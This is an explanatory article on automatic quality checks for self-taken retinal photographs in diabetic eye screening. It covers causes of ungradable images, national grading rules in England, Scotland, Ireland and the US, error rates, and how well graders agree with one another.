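# Automatic quality checks for retinal photographs that patients take themselves

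## What makes a retinal photograph unusable, and what does an automatic quality check do?

A fundus photograph is a colour picture of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, taken through the pupil. Eye-screening programmes, especially those for people with diabetes, rely on these photographs to find disease while treatment can still protect sight. Some photographs are too dark, blurred or badly framed for a trained grader to judge safely, and programmes class these as ungradable. An automatic quality check is software that assesses a photograph while the person is still at the camera and either accepts it or requests another.

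### The camera, the retina and diabetic eye disease

The retina gives off no light, so the camera has to light it and photograph it at the same time through the same small opening, the pupil. The main obstacle is the cornea, the clear front surface of the eye, which reflects much more light than the retina does. Of the eye's four main reflections, the one from the tear film and the front of the cornea harms the picture most, according to *Glare-free retinal imaging using a portable light field fundus camera*.

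Camera designers get round this by sending light into and out of the eye through different parts of the pupil. *In vivo fundus imaging and computational refocusing with a diffuser-based fundus camera* (Simmerer, Morakis and colleagues, 2025) describes the layout of a commercial Canon camera adapted for an experiment. Light first passes through a ring-shaped slit, and lenses project an image of that ring onto the outer part of the pupil. From there the light spreads over the retina. The returning light leaves through the unlit middle of the pupil, passes through a hole in a mirror and forms the picture on a sensor.

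The arrangement works only when the ring sits squarely inside the pupil. If the camera is off-centre, too near or too far away, stray reflections enter the picture. If the pupil is too narrow, the iris blocks part of the light and the photograph comes out dark. Cameras designed for use without eye drops can work through pupils as small as about 4 mm. A small pupil also limits how much of the retina the camera can photograph (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Surface Glare Suppression in Retinal Imaging*).

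Timing matters too, because the pupil starts to narrow about 200 milliseconds after bright light reaches it. Simmerer and colleagues lined up their camera under near-infrared light in a dark room, then took three 40-millisecond exposures before the pupil could react. The pupil still narrows afterwards, so a second attempt straight after a flash starts with a smaller pupil. Many programmes avoid this problem by widening the pupil with eye drops (mydriasis). NHS England warns in *Your guide to diabetic eye screening* that the drops may blur sight for up to six hours and that people should not drive until their sight clears.

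A typical screening photograph has a 45-degree field of view and shows a round, orange-red area of retina. The most obvious landmark is the optic disc, a pale patch on the side nearer the nose. Nerve fibres leave the eye there, and the main blood vessels enter and leave. The macula, the region responsible for detailed central vision, is on the other side of the photograph, and the fovea is a small darker spot at its centre. To give graders in England an exact boundary, the NHS Diabetic Eye Screening Programme defines the macula as a circle centred on the fovea, with a radius that reaches the nearer edge of the disc. The vessels arch above and below the macula and fork into ever finer branches. The small branches blur before the large vessels do, so they are a convenient gauge of sharpness.

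Diabetic retinopathy is damage to these vessels from high blood glucose, which makes them leak or become blocked. Early signs include small haemorrhages and microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in the vessel walls. In the most advanced stage, abnormal new vessels grow and may bleed. The NHS, in *Diabetic retinopathy*, says that the disease usually causes no symptoms at first and that treatment can help prevent further sight loss but cannot restore lost sight. Some people would therefore be treated too late if they waited for symptoms, and NHS England invites everyone with diabetes aged 12 or over to have their retinas photographed, every one or two years if no retinopathy is found.

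The early signs are so small that minor faults in a photograph matter. Blur can hide a microaneurysm, and a speck on the lens can look like one. To avoid mistaking a speck for a microaneurysm, graders in England check whether the same spot appears on overlapping photographs.

### Why photographs fail

*Addressing Technical Failures in a Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Program* (Brennan, Kelly and colleagues, 2024), a study of the Irish national programme, divides ungradable photographs into those caused by poor capture and those caused by the patient's eye. For a quality check, it is more useful to divide them by whether another attempt is likely to help, and the two groupings do not always match.

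The table combines practical advice on this point from three sets of instructions for camera operators. *Diabetic Eye Screening Services in Scotland* (2003) is an NHS Scotland training handbook, the *Quick Guide to Successful Photos* comes from the Flaum Eye Institute at the University of Rochester in New York State, and *Taking good retinal images for DR screening* (2023) is by Tench-Norbal, who screens patients in St Lucia.

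| Fault | How the photograph looks | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Camera off-centre | Yellow or orange crescent | Moves the camera the opposite way |
| Camera too far from the eye | Blue haze around the edge | Moves it forward |
| Camera too close | Bright blue-white reflection in the middle | Moves it back |
| Person not looking at the target | Wrong area of retina in the picture | Repeats the instruction, or gives the other eye something to follow |
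| Eyelashes in the way | Pale streaks | Asks for a few blinks and then a wide-open eye, or holds the lid |
| Blink during the flash | Orange or red, with no detail | Holds the lid and repeats |
| Bright room | Overexposed centre, dark edges | Darkens the room |
| Dirt on the lens | Spots in the same place in every photograph | Cleans the lens |

Poor focus and movement can also be corrected. Eyes differ in how strongly they bend light, so the camera has to adjust its focus for each one. A person who moves as the picture is taken can spoil it even if the focus was correct.

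A blink probably won't recur, so retaking the photograph is enough. Most of the other faults in the table will recur unless somebody knows what to change and changes it. Dirt on the lens is the clearest case, since it spoils one patient's photographs after another. Brennan and colleagues audited failures in the Irish programme. Lens artefacts contributed to 46% of the failures they audited from the first month, in 2019, and 4% of those from the last, in 2021, after the programme had improved its camera servicing.

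Cataract, a clouding of the lens inside the eye, is the most common fault that retaking the photograph doesn't fix. It makes the whole picture hazy, and the Flaum Eye Institute tells operators, "Nothing can be done to get through opacity in eyes." Scars on the cornea have a similar effect. Brennan and colleagues reviewed 250 failures, 50 drawn at random from each of five months, and found cataract in 52%. They could not tell whether cataract was present in another 23%, mostly because nobody had photographed the front of the eye. Among the 120 failures they did not attribute to cataract, 31 involved lens artefacts and 29 involved a poorly widened pupil.

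Those proportions describe the failures that remained after trained photographers, working mostly with widened pupils, had corrected many of the faults in the table. People photographing their own eyes would presumably correct fewer of these faults, so cataract would account for a smaller share of their failures even if it were just as common.

Retinal photographs can still be poor after cataract surgery. In *The Assessment of Retinal Image Quality Using a Non-Mydriatic Fundus Camera*, Chan, Wang and colleagues (2024) rated 30.8% of 1,328 photographs as poor. Trained staff at rural clinics in Taiwan had taken the photographs without eye drops. Both cataracts and the artificial lenses that replace them raised the risk of a poor photograph. The team suspects that the artificial lens reflects the camera's flash, but did not test this directly.

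Small pupils and drooping eyelids can sometimes be overcome. Closing the eyes for a few moments in a dim room may widen the pupil enough, and drops usually widen it more. But diabetes can damage the nerves that open the pupil, so the people who most need screening tend to have smaller pupils in the dark, and some also respond poorly to drops. For a drooping lid, NHS Scotland advises that the photographer or the patient hold the eye open, and that the patient keep the other eye open too, to prevent squeezing. Without that help, photography may be impossible.

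Skilled staff can sometimes work around even a cataract by taking extra photographs from slightly different positions and piecing together the clear parts, a technique known as jigsawing. The Irish failure rate fell from 9% in March 2019 to 6% in April 2019 after photographers began attempting an additional view of each eye. There was no comparison group, and the programme was making other improvements in the same period, so the extra view may not explain the whole fall. Still, the fall suggests that whether a fault can be fixed depends partly on who takes the photograph.

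### What the quality check does

In England, the NHS Diabetic Eye Screening Programme requires the screener to decide at the moment of capture whether the photographs of each eye are adequate. If they are not, the screener should, where appropriate, reposition the patient, take extra views, switch to the camera's small-pupil setting, and photograph the front of the eye to record what is in the way. An automatic check makes the decision about quality but does not, by itself, take these corrective steps.

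*Performance of a Retinal Imaging Camera With On-Device Intelligence for Primary Care* (Silvestrini, Lui and colleagues, 2025) describes one such check, in a tabletop camera that the American company Verily designed for use without eye drops in ordinary doctors' clinics. The camera first fires a burst of flashes, which the patient perceives as one, and takes up to 30 frames in under 200 milliseconds. Software then merges the better parts of these frames into a single photograph.

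Next, a model estimates the probability that each pixel shows retina clearly, without darkness, overexposure, blur or haze. From these probabilities, the software calculates one score for the whole photograph and compares it with a fixed threshold that the developers chose in advance. If the score is above the threshold, the camera accepts the photograph. Otherwise, it tells the operator to take another, until one passes or the operator has taken three of that eye.

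The limit of three matters because some eyes will never pass. Without it, a person with a dense cataract would face repeated flashes and still not get a usable photograph. An eye that yields no gradable photograph after the permitted retakes is a persistent failure, and the person needs another kind of examination. This is usually a slit-lamp examination, in which a clinician looks directly into the eye through a microscope.

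A quality check estimates only how well the retina is visible in a photograph. It is easily confused with software that looks for disease, which estimates whether the photograph shows, for example, retinopathy severe enough to need a specialist. A quality check should pass a sharp photograph of a badly damaged retina and fail a murky photograph of a healthy one, so a patient can't learn anything about the health of the eye from a pass.

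Visibility and gradability also differ slightly, as the Verily study shows. Three ophthalmologists rated the photographs independently, and by majority view 30 of the 50 that the check had refused were gradable. The team's explanation is that a grader who can plainly see a lesion may be able to grade a poor photograph, while the check takes no account of disease. The check made the opposite error once, passing a clear photograph that the graders could not use because the optic disc was out of position. Clarity and field definition, meaning whether the right area of retina is in the picture, need separate tests because a score for clarity alone will miss a patient who was looking the wrong way.

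### Counting the mistakes

Any cutoff produces two kinds of mistake. As an invented example, suppose a clinic takes 100 photographs, and trained graders later find 20 ungradable and 80 gradable.

| | Ungradable | Gradable | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Check requests a retake | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Check accepts | 4 | 72 | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The sensitivity of the quality check is the share of ungradable photographs that it rejects, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The four it accepts are false acceptances. The eight gradable photographs it rejects are false rejections, and the false rejection rate is 8 of 80, or 10%. These figures assume that the graders' verdicts are correct.

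A false rejection exposes the patient to another flash and may frustrate them. A false acceptance is discovered only at grading, after the patient has gone home, and may lead to a second appointment and a delay in finding disease. Developers can make one mistake less common by moving the cutoff, but the other then becomes more common. A stricter cutoff might catch 19 of the 20 ungradable photographs but refuse 24 of the 80 gradable ones, raising sensitivity to 95% and the false rejection rate to 30%.

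The share of retake requests that are unnecessary also depends on how often photographs are ungradable. Suppose a better-run clinic uses the original cutoff, and only 10 of its 200 photographs are ungradable. The check catches 8 of them and refuses 19 of the 190 gradable photographs. Its error rates are the same as in the first clinic, but 19 of its 27 retake requests are unnecessary, compared with 8 of 24 there.

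The Verily results follow this pattern. Of 343 photographs, the ophthalmologists judged 21 ungradable, and the check caught 20 of these, a sensitivity of 95%. It also rejected 30 of the 322 gradable ones, about 9%. So 30 of its 50 requests for a retake were unnecessary, even though it classified 91% of all the photographs correctly. With only 21 ungradable photographs, one more miss would have lowered the sensitivity by almost five percentage points.

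Each of these counts depends on what graders mean by ungradable, and programmes wrote their definitions for professionals. The definitions rely on a photographer who can tell an eyelash from a cataract, lift a lid or offer drops, and on a grader who can look at all the photographs of an eye together. A person alone with a camera has neither, and can't tell from a single score which fault to fix. It is unclear whether software based on these definitions can guide an untrained person.

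## When does a screening programme call a photograph ungradable?

Whether a photograph is ungradable depends on what the grader has to find in it. In eye screening, that is mainly referable disease, which is severe enough for the programme to send the person to an eye specialist. Programmes differ in what they count as referable and in how many photographs of each eye a grader sees, so a photograph that passes in one country can fail in another. The rules described here all concern photographs that trained staff took.

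### England: two photographs, one verdict

Under the NHS Diabetic Eye Screening Programme's guidance, updated in March 2026, screeners take two 45-degree photographs of each eye at a routine visit, one centred on the fovea and one on the optic disc. All the photographs of one eye from one visit form an image set. Graders consider field definition and clarity together and rate the whole set as adequate or inadequate.

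| Photograph | Right area of retina | Clear enough |
|---|---|---|
| Centred on the macula | Centre of the fovea more than 2 DD from the edge | Third-generation vessels visible within the macula |
| Centred on the disc | Complete disc more than 2 DD from the edge | Fine vessels visible on the surface of the disc |

DD stands for disc diameter, the width of the optic disc, which is a convenient unit of length because the disc appears in the photograph itself. A vessel's generation depends on the number of forks between it and the disc, so third-generation vessels, used here to judge sharpness, are the fine branches two forks beyond the main trunks. Fine detail on the disc matters because abnormal new vessels can grow there.

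These rules still leave room for judgement. Graders in a 2022 study, *Impact of targeted diabetic retinopathy training for graders in Vietnam*, used an earlier English wording, which required vessels to be visible within 1 DD of the centre of the fovea. The current wording, from 2026, refers to the macula, a larger area. Under a literal reading, a photograph with a blurred centre and sharp vessels further out would fail the old test but could pass the new one. However, the NHS Diabetic Eye Screening Programme describes the 2026 wording as a simplified rewrite with no changes to the programme, so graders should presumably still reject that photograph.

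The verdict applies to the whole set of photographs, so one bad photograph doesn't necessarily make the set ungradable. If an eyelash hides part of the macula, the screener can take another picture, and the grader judges the pictures together. The screener records a verdict at the camera, but every set goes to a grader regardless of quality. Graders at each later stage can change the verdict, and the last verdict is final. They should mark a set adequate only if they are confident that it is.

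### Scotland: one photograph

Scottish graders work from a single 45-degree photograph of each eye, centred on the macula. *Diabetic Eye Screening Grading Scheme Guidance* (Gavin, Lee and colleagues, 2025) requires the fovea to be at least 2 disc diameters from the edge of the image, almost the same distance as in England, and the third-generation vessels around it to be visible. Because there is no second photograph to cover the disc, this one must also show the whole disc with a rim of retina around it.

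The Scottish disease grades help explain the choice of 2 DD. To grade disease in the macula, graders look for hard exudates, which are deposits left by leaking vessels, within 2 DD of the centre of the fovea. If the fovea is at least that far from the edge of the photograph, this whole area is in the picture.

A photograph is clear enough if a grader would identify referable disease if it were present, so an adequate photograph can still hide a mild sign. In Scotland, people with a single microaneurysm and people with no retinopathy both normally return for screening in 12 months. People found to have no retinopathy at two screenings in a row wait 24 months, so overlooking a microaneurysm could add a year between visits. Missing a cluster of new vessels would be far more serious, because those patients need an urgent referral.

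### Ireland: an estimated share of the retina

Irish graders also see at least two photographs of each eye, but they judge quality by how much of the retina is clearly visible. Brennan and colleagues report that this must be at least an estimated 85%, and that graders can combine the clear parts of several photographs to reach it. The 85% presumably refers to the area that the standard photographs should cover, since two 45-degree views show only part of the retina.

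An area threshold treats all parts of the retina alike, although a hidden patch matters much more if it includes the fovea. The Irish National Screening Service's *Standards for Quality Assurance in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (2019) also define an ungradable image as any image without a grade for both retinopathy and maculopathy (disease in the macula). An image is therefore ungradable if the grader cannot assess the macula, even if the rest of the retina is clear.

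The Irish standards require fewer than 7% of people screened to have an ungradable result, and set a target range of 2.5% to 6.3%. A lower limit makes sense if a very low rate can mean that graders are passing poor photographs. Brennan and colleagues put the Scottish maximum at 2.5%, but the difference between the two maximums is weak evidence about the quality of the photography, because the programmes take different numbers of photographs and apply different tests to them. Scotland also never fails a photograph that shows referable disease.

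### When visible disease outweighs a poor picture

A small clear area of a photograph can be enough to show that disease is present, but a grader needs to see nearly all of the relevant retina to rule it out. If haze covers half of the image and the clear half shows abnormal new vessels, the grader already knows that this person needs a specialist. But if the clear half looks healthy, the hidden half could still contain new vessels.

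Gavin and colleagues define any image with visible referable disease as adequate. The Scottish grading software enforces this rule by overriding a grader's code for an inadequate photograph if the grader also records features that require referral to an eye clinic.

England gets a similar result but leaves the set of photographs marked inadequate. The grader records any visible signs, and the software determines the outcome. The codes come from the NHS Diabetic Eye Screening Programme's *Grading definitions for referable disease*.

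| Signs visible in an inadequate set | Code | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No retinopathy | R0 | U (ungradable) |
| Background retinopathy, the mild stage | R1 | U |
| Treated retinopathy that has stayed stable | R3S | U |
| Referable disease in the macula | M1 | Referral grade |
| Pre-proliferative retinopathy, before new vessels grow | R2 | Referral grade |
| Active proliferative retinopathy, with new vessels | R3A | Referral grade |

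Treated, stable disease is among the U results even though it was once serious. A grader can call it stable only by comparing the new photographs with a reference set taken around the time the patient left hospital care, and a murky set does not allow that comparison. A referral grade does not always mean a hospital visit. People with the lower-risk form of pre-proliferative disease go first to digital surveillance, where the screening service monitors them with additional photographs.

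Patients therefore follow much the same route in both countries, but the records differ. A hazy photograph that shows new vessels counts as adequate in Scotland, while in England the set remains inadequate. Anyone comparing failure rates, or using these verdicts as examples for software, needs to know which country's convention was used.

### Definitions in the United States and in research

American definitions vary with the purpose of the photographs. Duncan, Barrett and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Standard 7-Field, Clarus, and Optos Ultrawidefield Imaging Systems*, describe grading at the Wisconsin Reading Center with the seven-photograph method that clinical trials have long used. Graders place each eye on a detailed severity scale, so they need to see the outer fields as well as the centre. They call a set ungradable if they cannot evaluate the macula or the disc, or if two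 or more of the outer fields are each at least half compromised. They still record any proliferative disease they see, regardless of image quality.

A screening network in Kentucky used a more lenient test. *Implementation and sustainment of a statewide telemedicine diabetic retinopathy screening network* (Bastos de Carvalho, Ware and colleagues, 2020) describes 22 clinics where existing staff, trained in a single session, took one photograph of each eye without drops. Retina specialists called a photograph ungradable only if they could see no disease and could not rule out subtle disease "for at least 60% of the macula". The wording could mean either that 60% of the macula must be clear for the photograph to pass, or that 60% must be hidden for it to fail. On either reading, a specialist could accept a photograph with a substantial part of the macula obscured.

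The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used a much looser standard for a national health survey. Under the *NHANES Digital Grading Protocol* (2005), a photograph is gradable if an area the size of the optic disc shows retinal detail. The grader then answers separately for each type of lesion. If the grader sees no sign of the lesion and more than half of the relevant area is missing or obscured, the grader records "cannot grade" rather than "none". A lesion visible anywhere in the photograph counts, even if the rest is unreadable. The survey was meant to estimate how common eye diseases are, and a partly readable photograph can still contribute to that estimate.

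The CDC protocol also shows that the quality a photograph needs depends on what the grader is looking for. Its "borderline" focus rating covers photographs in which a grader might miss small lesions but could still see large ones, such as an area where the retina has wasted away. Such a photograph can be used to find advanced macular degeneration but not to rule out early diabetic retinopathy. *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema*, published in 2018, describes a telemedicine programme for American Indians and Alaska Natives in which readers could report an eye's images as ungradable for one condition and still grade them for another.

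Research studies have used other thresholds. The 2023 Brazilian study *Clinical validation of a smartphone-based retinal camera for diabetic retinopathy screening* counted a photograph as gradable if at least 80% of it was visible and ophthalmologists could assess the vessels to at least the third branch. The Egyptian study *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy in patients with diabetes*, from the same year, allowed up to a third of the photograph to be unassessable if its framing, exposure and focus did not prevent proper grading.

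Other researchers rate quality on a scale and then choose a cutoff. Sam, Rizwan and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, used a three-level scale in a hospital outpatient department in Liberia. They counted only the top level as gradable, and it required a clear view of the disc, the macula and the third-generation vessels. A photograph in the middle level could show the disc well enough and have blur or other faults over no more than a third to a half of its area, but it was ungradable because the macula was not visible enough.

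Shahzad, Mehmood and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic accuracy of a smartphone-based device (VistaView) for detection of diabetic retinopathy*, used a five-level scale in Pakistan with a much lower threshold for gradability. Graders called a photograph ungradable only if they could see no retinal detail. If they could see nothing smaller than haemorrhages and dense exudates, they called it "poor", one level above ungradable. The Liberian graders would have rejected the same photograph because it did not show third-generation vessels.

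*Ocular Factors Affecting AI Diagnosis in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening for Resource-Limited Regions* (2026) uses a four-level quality scale. A photograph with three or four quality problems is placed in the third level if ophthalmologists can still grade every lesion, and in the lowest level only if there is at least one lesion they cannot grade. A published rate of ungradable photographs is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the study defined "ungradable", even when comparing studies that used similar cameras and patients.

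### One photograph under four sets of rules

An invented example shows how much the choice of rules matters. A screener takes a photograph meant to be centred on the macula, but the camera points slightly to one side, so the frame cuts off part of the disc. The fovea is still almost 3 DD from the nearest edge. Haze hides the bottom fifth of the picture but does not reach the macula, where the third-generation vessels are visible. The photograph shows no sign of disease.

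| Rules | Verdict on this photograph | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| England | Passes as the macular photograph | Fovea and vessels meet the rule, and a second photograph covers the disc |
| Scotland | Fails | Part of the disc is missing |
| Ireland | Fails on its own | About 80% is clear, which is less than 85% |
| Kentucky | Passes | A specialist can rule out subtle disease across the macula |

The English result is provisional because it also depends on the disc-centred photograph. If that photograph is sharp, the set is adequate. If it is blurred and the screener cannot replace it, the set fails. The Irish result could change too. An extra view that recovered a third of the hazy area would raise the clear share to about 87%, enough to pass.

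If the clear part of the picture also shows abnormal new vessels, the photograph counts as adequate in Scotland and leads to an urgent referral, even though it is as hazy and badly framed as before. In England the patient receives a referral grade whether or not the second photograph is sharp. A score based only on the sharpness and lighting of one photograph cannot reproduce these decisions, because they also depend on the other photographs and on any disease the grader finds.

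### What happens after a failure

In England, the next step depends first on whether the screener obtained any photographs. If there are none because equipment failed, the software records an incomplete visit and the local service invites the person again. If a physical or medical problem made photography impossible, the service may arrange a slit-lamp examination or follow its procedure for people who cannot take part.

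When photographs exist but the set receives a U, a senior grader decides what to do, with the help of the screener's notes. The NHS Diabetic Eye Screening Programme lists five possible outcomes:

- another appointment for photographs
- a slit-lamp examination
- referral to a hospital eye service
- exclusion of one eye from screening, if nobody can photograph it
- exclusion of the person, if further screening or treatment would be unsuitable

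The notes matter because the U grade alone does not show whether new photographs are likely to help. The local service then writes to the patient and their family doctor.

Scotland's screening programme classes an inadequate photograph as a technical failure and arranges another type of examination, which in practice has meant a slit-lamp examination. *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland*, a 2012 study, found that staff had only recently begun to enter slit-lamp results routinely in the central database. For 7.6% of the people screened in the study period, the database held an ungradable photograph and no slit-lamp result, so researchers could not tell whether these people had had the slit-lamp examination.

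Ireland also sends people with ungradable photographs for a slit-lamp examination. It aims to schedule at least 80% of these examinations within 42 business days of the screening visit, which is seven weeks because the National Screening Service counts six business days a week. If the programme then refers someone to an eye clinic because their images are ungradable, it treats the referral as routine. The standard is for 95% of routine referrals to be seen within 108 business days, or 18 weeks, compared with four weeks for urgent ones. Someone with new vessels that the photographs don't show could therefore wait much longer than someone whose new vessels are visible.

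The Kentucky network advised people with ungradable photographs to have an eye examination with widened pupils within three months, the same limit it gave people with moderate retinopathy. Over five years, 3,383 of its 13,923 screening visits ended in a referral for poor image quality. These were 59% of all referrals, more than twice as many as those for diabetic eye disease. So even a lenient definition can send many people for another examination when clinic staff take a single photograph without drops.

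Researchers must also decide how to count people whose photographs are ungradable. The Brazilian team classed ungradable photographs as referable, so each one counted as a positive result. Sam and colleagues excluded people with no gradable eye when they calculated how accurately the software detected disease, so their result applies only to people with at least one gradable eye.

A referral protects the patient only if the examination takes place. In the Liberian study, when the camera's software rated a photograph insufficient, the optometrist tried up to twice more, then referred people whose images were still inadequate. The team also referred people with other eye problems that needed a closer look. Of the 739 people referred for either reason, 218 had the examination at the eye clinic.

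## How well do trained graders agree on which photographs are ungradable?

Two trained graders usually agree on whether a retinal photograph is gradable in 85 to 90% of cases. Most photographs are plainly good, though, and graders agree much less often about the bad ones. The evidence comes from photographs that staff took of patients, in some studies after only brief training.

### Agreement beyond chance

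In *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* (Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues, 2026), staff at 10 general practices in northern Denmark photographed the retinas of people with type 2 diabetes without using eye drops. Two experienced quality controllers rated every photograph as gradable or ungradable. They agreed on 89.2% of the photographs, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.53.

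The figures differ because two people who pass almost everything will often agree even if they never look at the photographs. Kappa removes that part of the agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the share of verdicts that would match if each grader rejected their usual proportion of photographs but chose them at random. A kappa of 0.53 means the controllers' agreement was about halfway between chance and perfect.

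Rearranging the formula gives a chance agreement of (0.892 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53), or about 77%, in the Danish study. That fits two controllers who each failed about 13% of the photographs, because 0.87 × 0.87 + 0.13 × 0.13 is also about 0.77.

Another published figure points the same way. Krogh and colleagues counted a photograph as ungradable if either controller failed it, which gave 18.6%. The controllers disagreed on 10.8%, so both of them failed only about 7.8%. If the disagreements split evenly, each controller failed 13.2%. For every 1,000 photographs, the verdicts would then look like this:

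| | Controller B fails | Controller B passes | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Controller A fails | 78 | 54 | 132 |
| Controller A passes | 54 | 814 | 868 |
| Total | 132 | 868 | 1,000 |

When one grader passed a photograph, the other also passed it 94% of the time, but when one failed a photograph, the other agreed only 59% of the time. The second figure matters more for a quality check, because its purpose is to catch bad photographs.

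Kappa also depends on how common bad photographs are. If each controller had failed half of the photographs and they had still agreed on 89.2%, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.78. If each had failed 5.4% and they had never failed the same photograph, they would again have agreed on 89.2%, but kappa would have been slightly below zero.

The Liberian study by Sam and colleagues shows this effect. Two optometrists rated 120 photographs on a three-level quality scale and agreed on 106, or 88.3%, almost the same as in Denmark. Their kappa was 0.81, which implies chance agreement of only about 39%. Chance agreement could be that low only if the optometrists put roughly half of the photographs, or more, in the two lower levels. Across the whole study, 27% of photographs were ungradable, so the sample of 120 apparently had a larger share of poor ones. The two pairs of graders may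 have been about equally consistent, although the Liberian team calls its agreement "almost perfect" and the Danish team calls its own "moderate".

### Results from other studies

Some of the highest published kappas come from Sri Lanka. Piyasena, Yip and colleagues (2019) trained nine general physicians to take photographs with a hand-held camera and grade them (*Diagnostic test accuracy of diabetic retinopathy screening by physician graders*). A photograph was ungradable if less than half of the retina was visible. On a sample of 212 image sets, two of the physicians each had a kappa of 0.90 with a retina specialist when the pupils were undilated. After eye drops to dilate the pupils, their kappas were 0.72 and 0.96.

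These results probably overstate how well ordinary graders agree, because the team had picked the two physicians for their close agreement with a retina specialist on a set of test images. Only 5 to 7% of eyes were ungradable after drops, so a few disagreements could change kappa substantially. The 95% confidence interval for the kappa of 0.72 is 0.56 to 0.89.

Piyasena and colleagues report raw agreement of 72.7% alongside the kappa of 0.96, which is puzzling because an ordinary kappa can never be higher than the raw agreement it is calculated from. Perhaps the percentages count exact matches across the study's four bands of visibility, while the kappas measure agreement only on whether a photograph was gradable.

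Agreement was lower in other studies. *Deep learning for gradability classification of handheld, non-mydriatic retinal images* (Nderitu, Nunez do Rio and colleagues, 2021) reports a kappa of 0.59 between two ophthalmologists for photographs taken in India, and cites earlier studies of specialists with kappas of 0.58 to 0.64.

Graders do not always agree with themselves either. When the same two ophthalmologists judged a sample of the Indian photographs again a week later, their kappas with their own earlier verdicts were 0.78 and 0.94. Nderitu and colleagues, citing the Sri Lankan study, give same-grader kappas of 0.48 and 0.85. The lower figure is about the level of agreement between the two Danish controllers.

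In *The assessment of fundus image quality labeling reliability among graders*, Laurik-Feuerstein, Sapahia and colleagues (2022) asked three ophthalmologists, an optometrist and four people with no medical background to sort 200 photographs as excellent, good, adequate or insufficient for grading. Everyone had a short tutorial first. The median weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.564.

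With the photographs in only two groups, the median rose to 0.665 (0.715 for the eye professionals and 0.625 for the others). But this grouping combined "adequate" photographs with insufficient ones, so it does not measure agreement on what is ungradable. The experiment also used equal numbers of all four classes, while real clinics produce a smaller share of bad photographs.

In another round, the graders used a more detailed form with 14 labels for specific faults, such as "too dark" or "missing macula", and the team worked out the quality class from their choices. Agreement hardly improved, with a two-group kappa of 0.670.

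*The diagnostic accuracy of diabetes retinopathy screening*, a study at two Kenyan county hospitals, describes 105 photographs that the third grader to assess them called ungradable. Another grader accepted 46 of them and recorded no retinopathy in 34. If the third grader was right, those 34 patients could have been told they had no retinopathy when their photographs were too poor to show whether they did.

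*External quality assurance for image grading* (Goatman, Philip and colleagues, 2012) describes a 2010 round of Scotland's national grader testing, in which 84 graders judged the same 100 photographs. The reference verdicts came from the 15 most senior graders, who called only three of the photographs ungradable. Of the 252 verdicts on those three, 82.5% would have led to a referral for a slit-lamp examination or for suspected disease. The rest would have left the patient to wait six or twelve months for another photograph. Graders were more consistent about the most advanced disease, where 90.4% of verdicts would have led to a referral, although three ungradable photographs are too few for a firm comparison.

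Before the 2010 round, the organisers sent out guidance that restated the rules for clarity and field definition, among other points. The median kappa for the decision to refer rose from 0.75 in 2008 to 0.78 in 2010. The photographs were the same both times, and the senior graders had discussed the contentious ones in between, so the guidance may not explain the whole increase.

### Why graders differ

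Graders can see nearly the same quality in a photograph and still disagree on whether it is gradable, because clarity varies by degrees and the verdict depends on a cutoff. In *Acquire continuous and precise score for fundus image quality assessment* (Gong, Deng and colleagues, 2025), six ophthalmologists scored 2,246 photographs from 0 to 100, with scores below 60 meaning "reject". Their scores agreed closely, with a standard deviation under 4.34 for half of the photographs. But if a photograph's scores average 62 with a standard deviation of 4.34, about two of the six ophthalmologists would reject it.

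Very bad photographs are easier to classify. The graders in the 2022 labelling experiment took a median of 1.8 seconds to call a photograph insufficient, and 3.35 to 4 seconds to choose any other class.

Graders may also be looking for different diseases. *AIROGS* (de Vente, Vermeer and colleagues, 2023) describes a collection of about 113,000 photographs labelled for glaucoma, which damages the optic nerve. Graders called a photograph ungradable only if they could not see enough to decide whether it showed referable glaucoma. Most of the signs they looked for are on or near the optic disc, so they could accept a photograph with a sharp disc and a blurred macula, which a grader looking for diabetic retinopathy should reject.

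Under the Scottish rule that visible referable disease makes a photograph adequate, a disagreement about disease can cause a disagreement about quality. Suppose two graders agree on how hazy a photograph is, but only one notices a faint patch of new vessels. That grader records an adequate photograph with disease, while the other calls the photograph ungradable.

The screen a grader uses also matters. Piyasena and colleagues noticed that photographs look better on a small screen than on an ordinary monitor. They suggest this is one reason why another team, which graded on the camera's own display, found 89.4% of its photographs gradable. In the Danish practices, the camera enlarged each new photograph for two seconds, after which staff had to reopen it for a closer look. Krogh and colleagues suspect that some did not. To avoid such differences, the three graders in *A Deep Learning System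 for Automated Quality Evaluation of Optic Disc Photographs* (Chan, Tang and colleagues, 2023) used the same computer in the same lighting.

Finally, some graders judge a single photograph and others the whole image set. The glaucoma graders saw up to three photographs of each eye, one at a time, and moved to the next only after rejecting the previous one. The dataset keeps one photograph per eye and uses an ungradable one only if the eye had no gradable one. Blinks and other temporary faults are therefore probably rarer among its ungradable photographs than among the photographs a quality check would assess at the camera.

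### Settling disagreements

Developers usually want one label for each photograph, so they need a rule for photographs on which graders disagree. The Danish team counted a photograph as ungradable if either controller rejected it. Under this cautious rule, 18.6% of photographs were ungradable, compared with about 7.8% if the team had required both controllers to reject. The final label does not record which photographs only one controller rejected.

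The result of a majority vote does not show how close the vote was. In the Scottish exercise, at least two-thirds of the 15 senior graders had to agree on whether a photograph needed a referral, so votes of 10 to 5 and 15 to 0 were treated the same. The organisers left out the 10 photographs without a two-thirds majority because they wanted to find clear mistakes, and they could not tell who was mistaken about a disputed photograph. Goatman and colleagues preferred separate votes to a committee because they thought a committee would settle on a "correct" answer even when the photograph was uncertain.

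Another common method is adjudication, in which a senior grader decides the cases on which the others disagree. Both Sam and colleagues and de Vente and colleagues used it. The senior grader never sees the photographs on which the others agree, so their shared mistakes go uncorrected.

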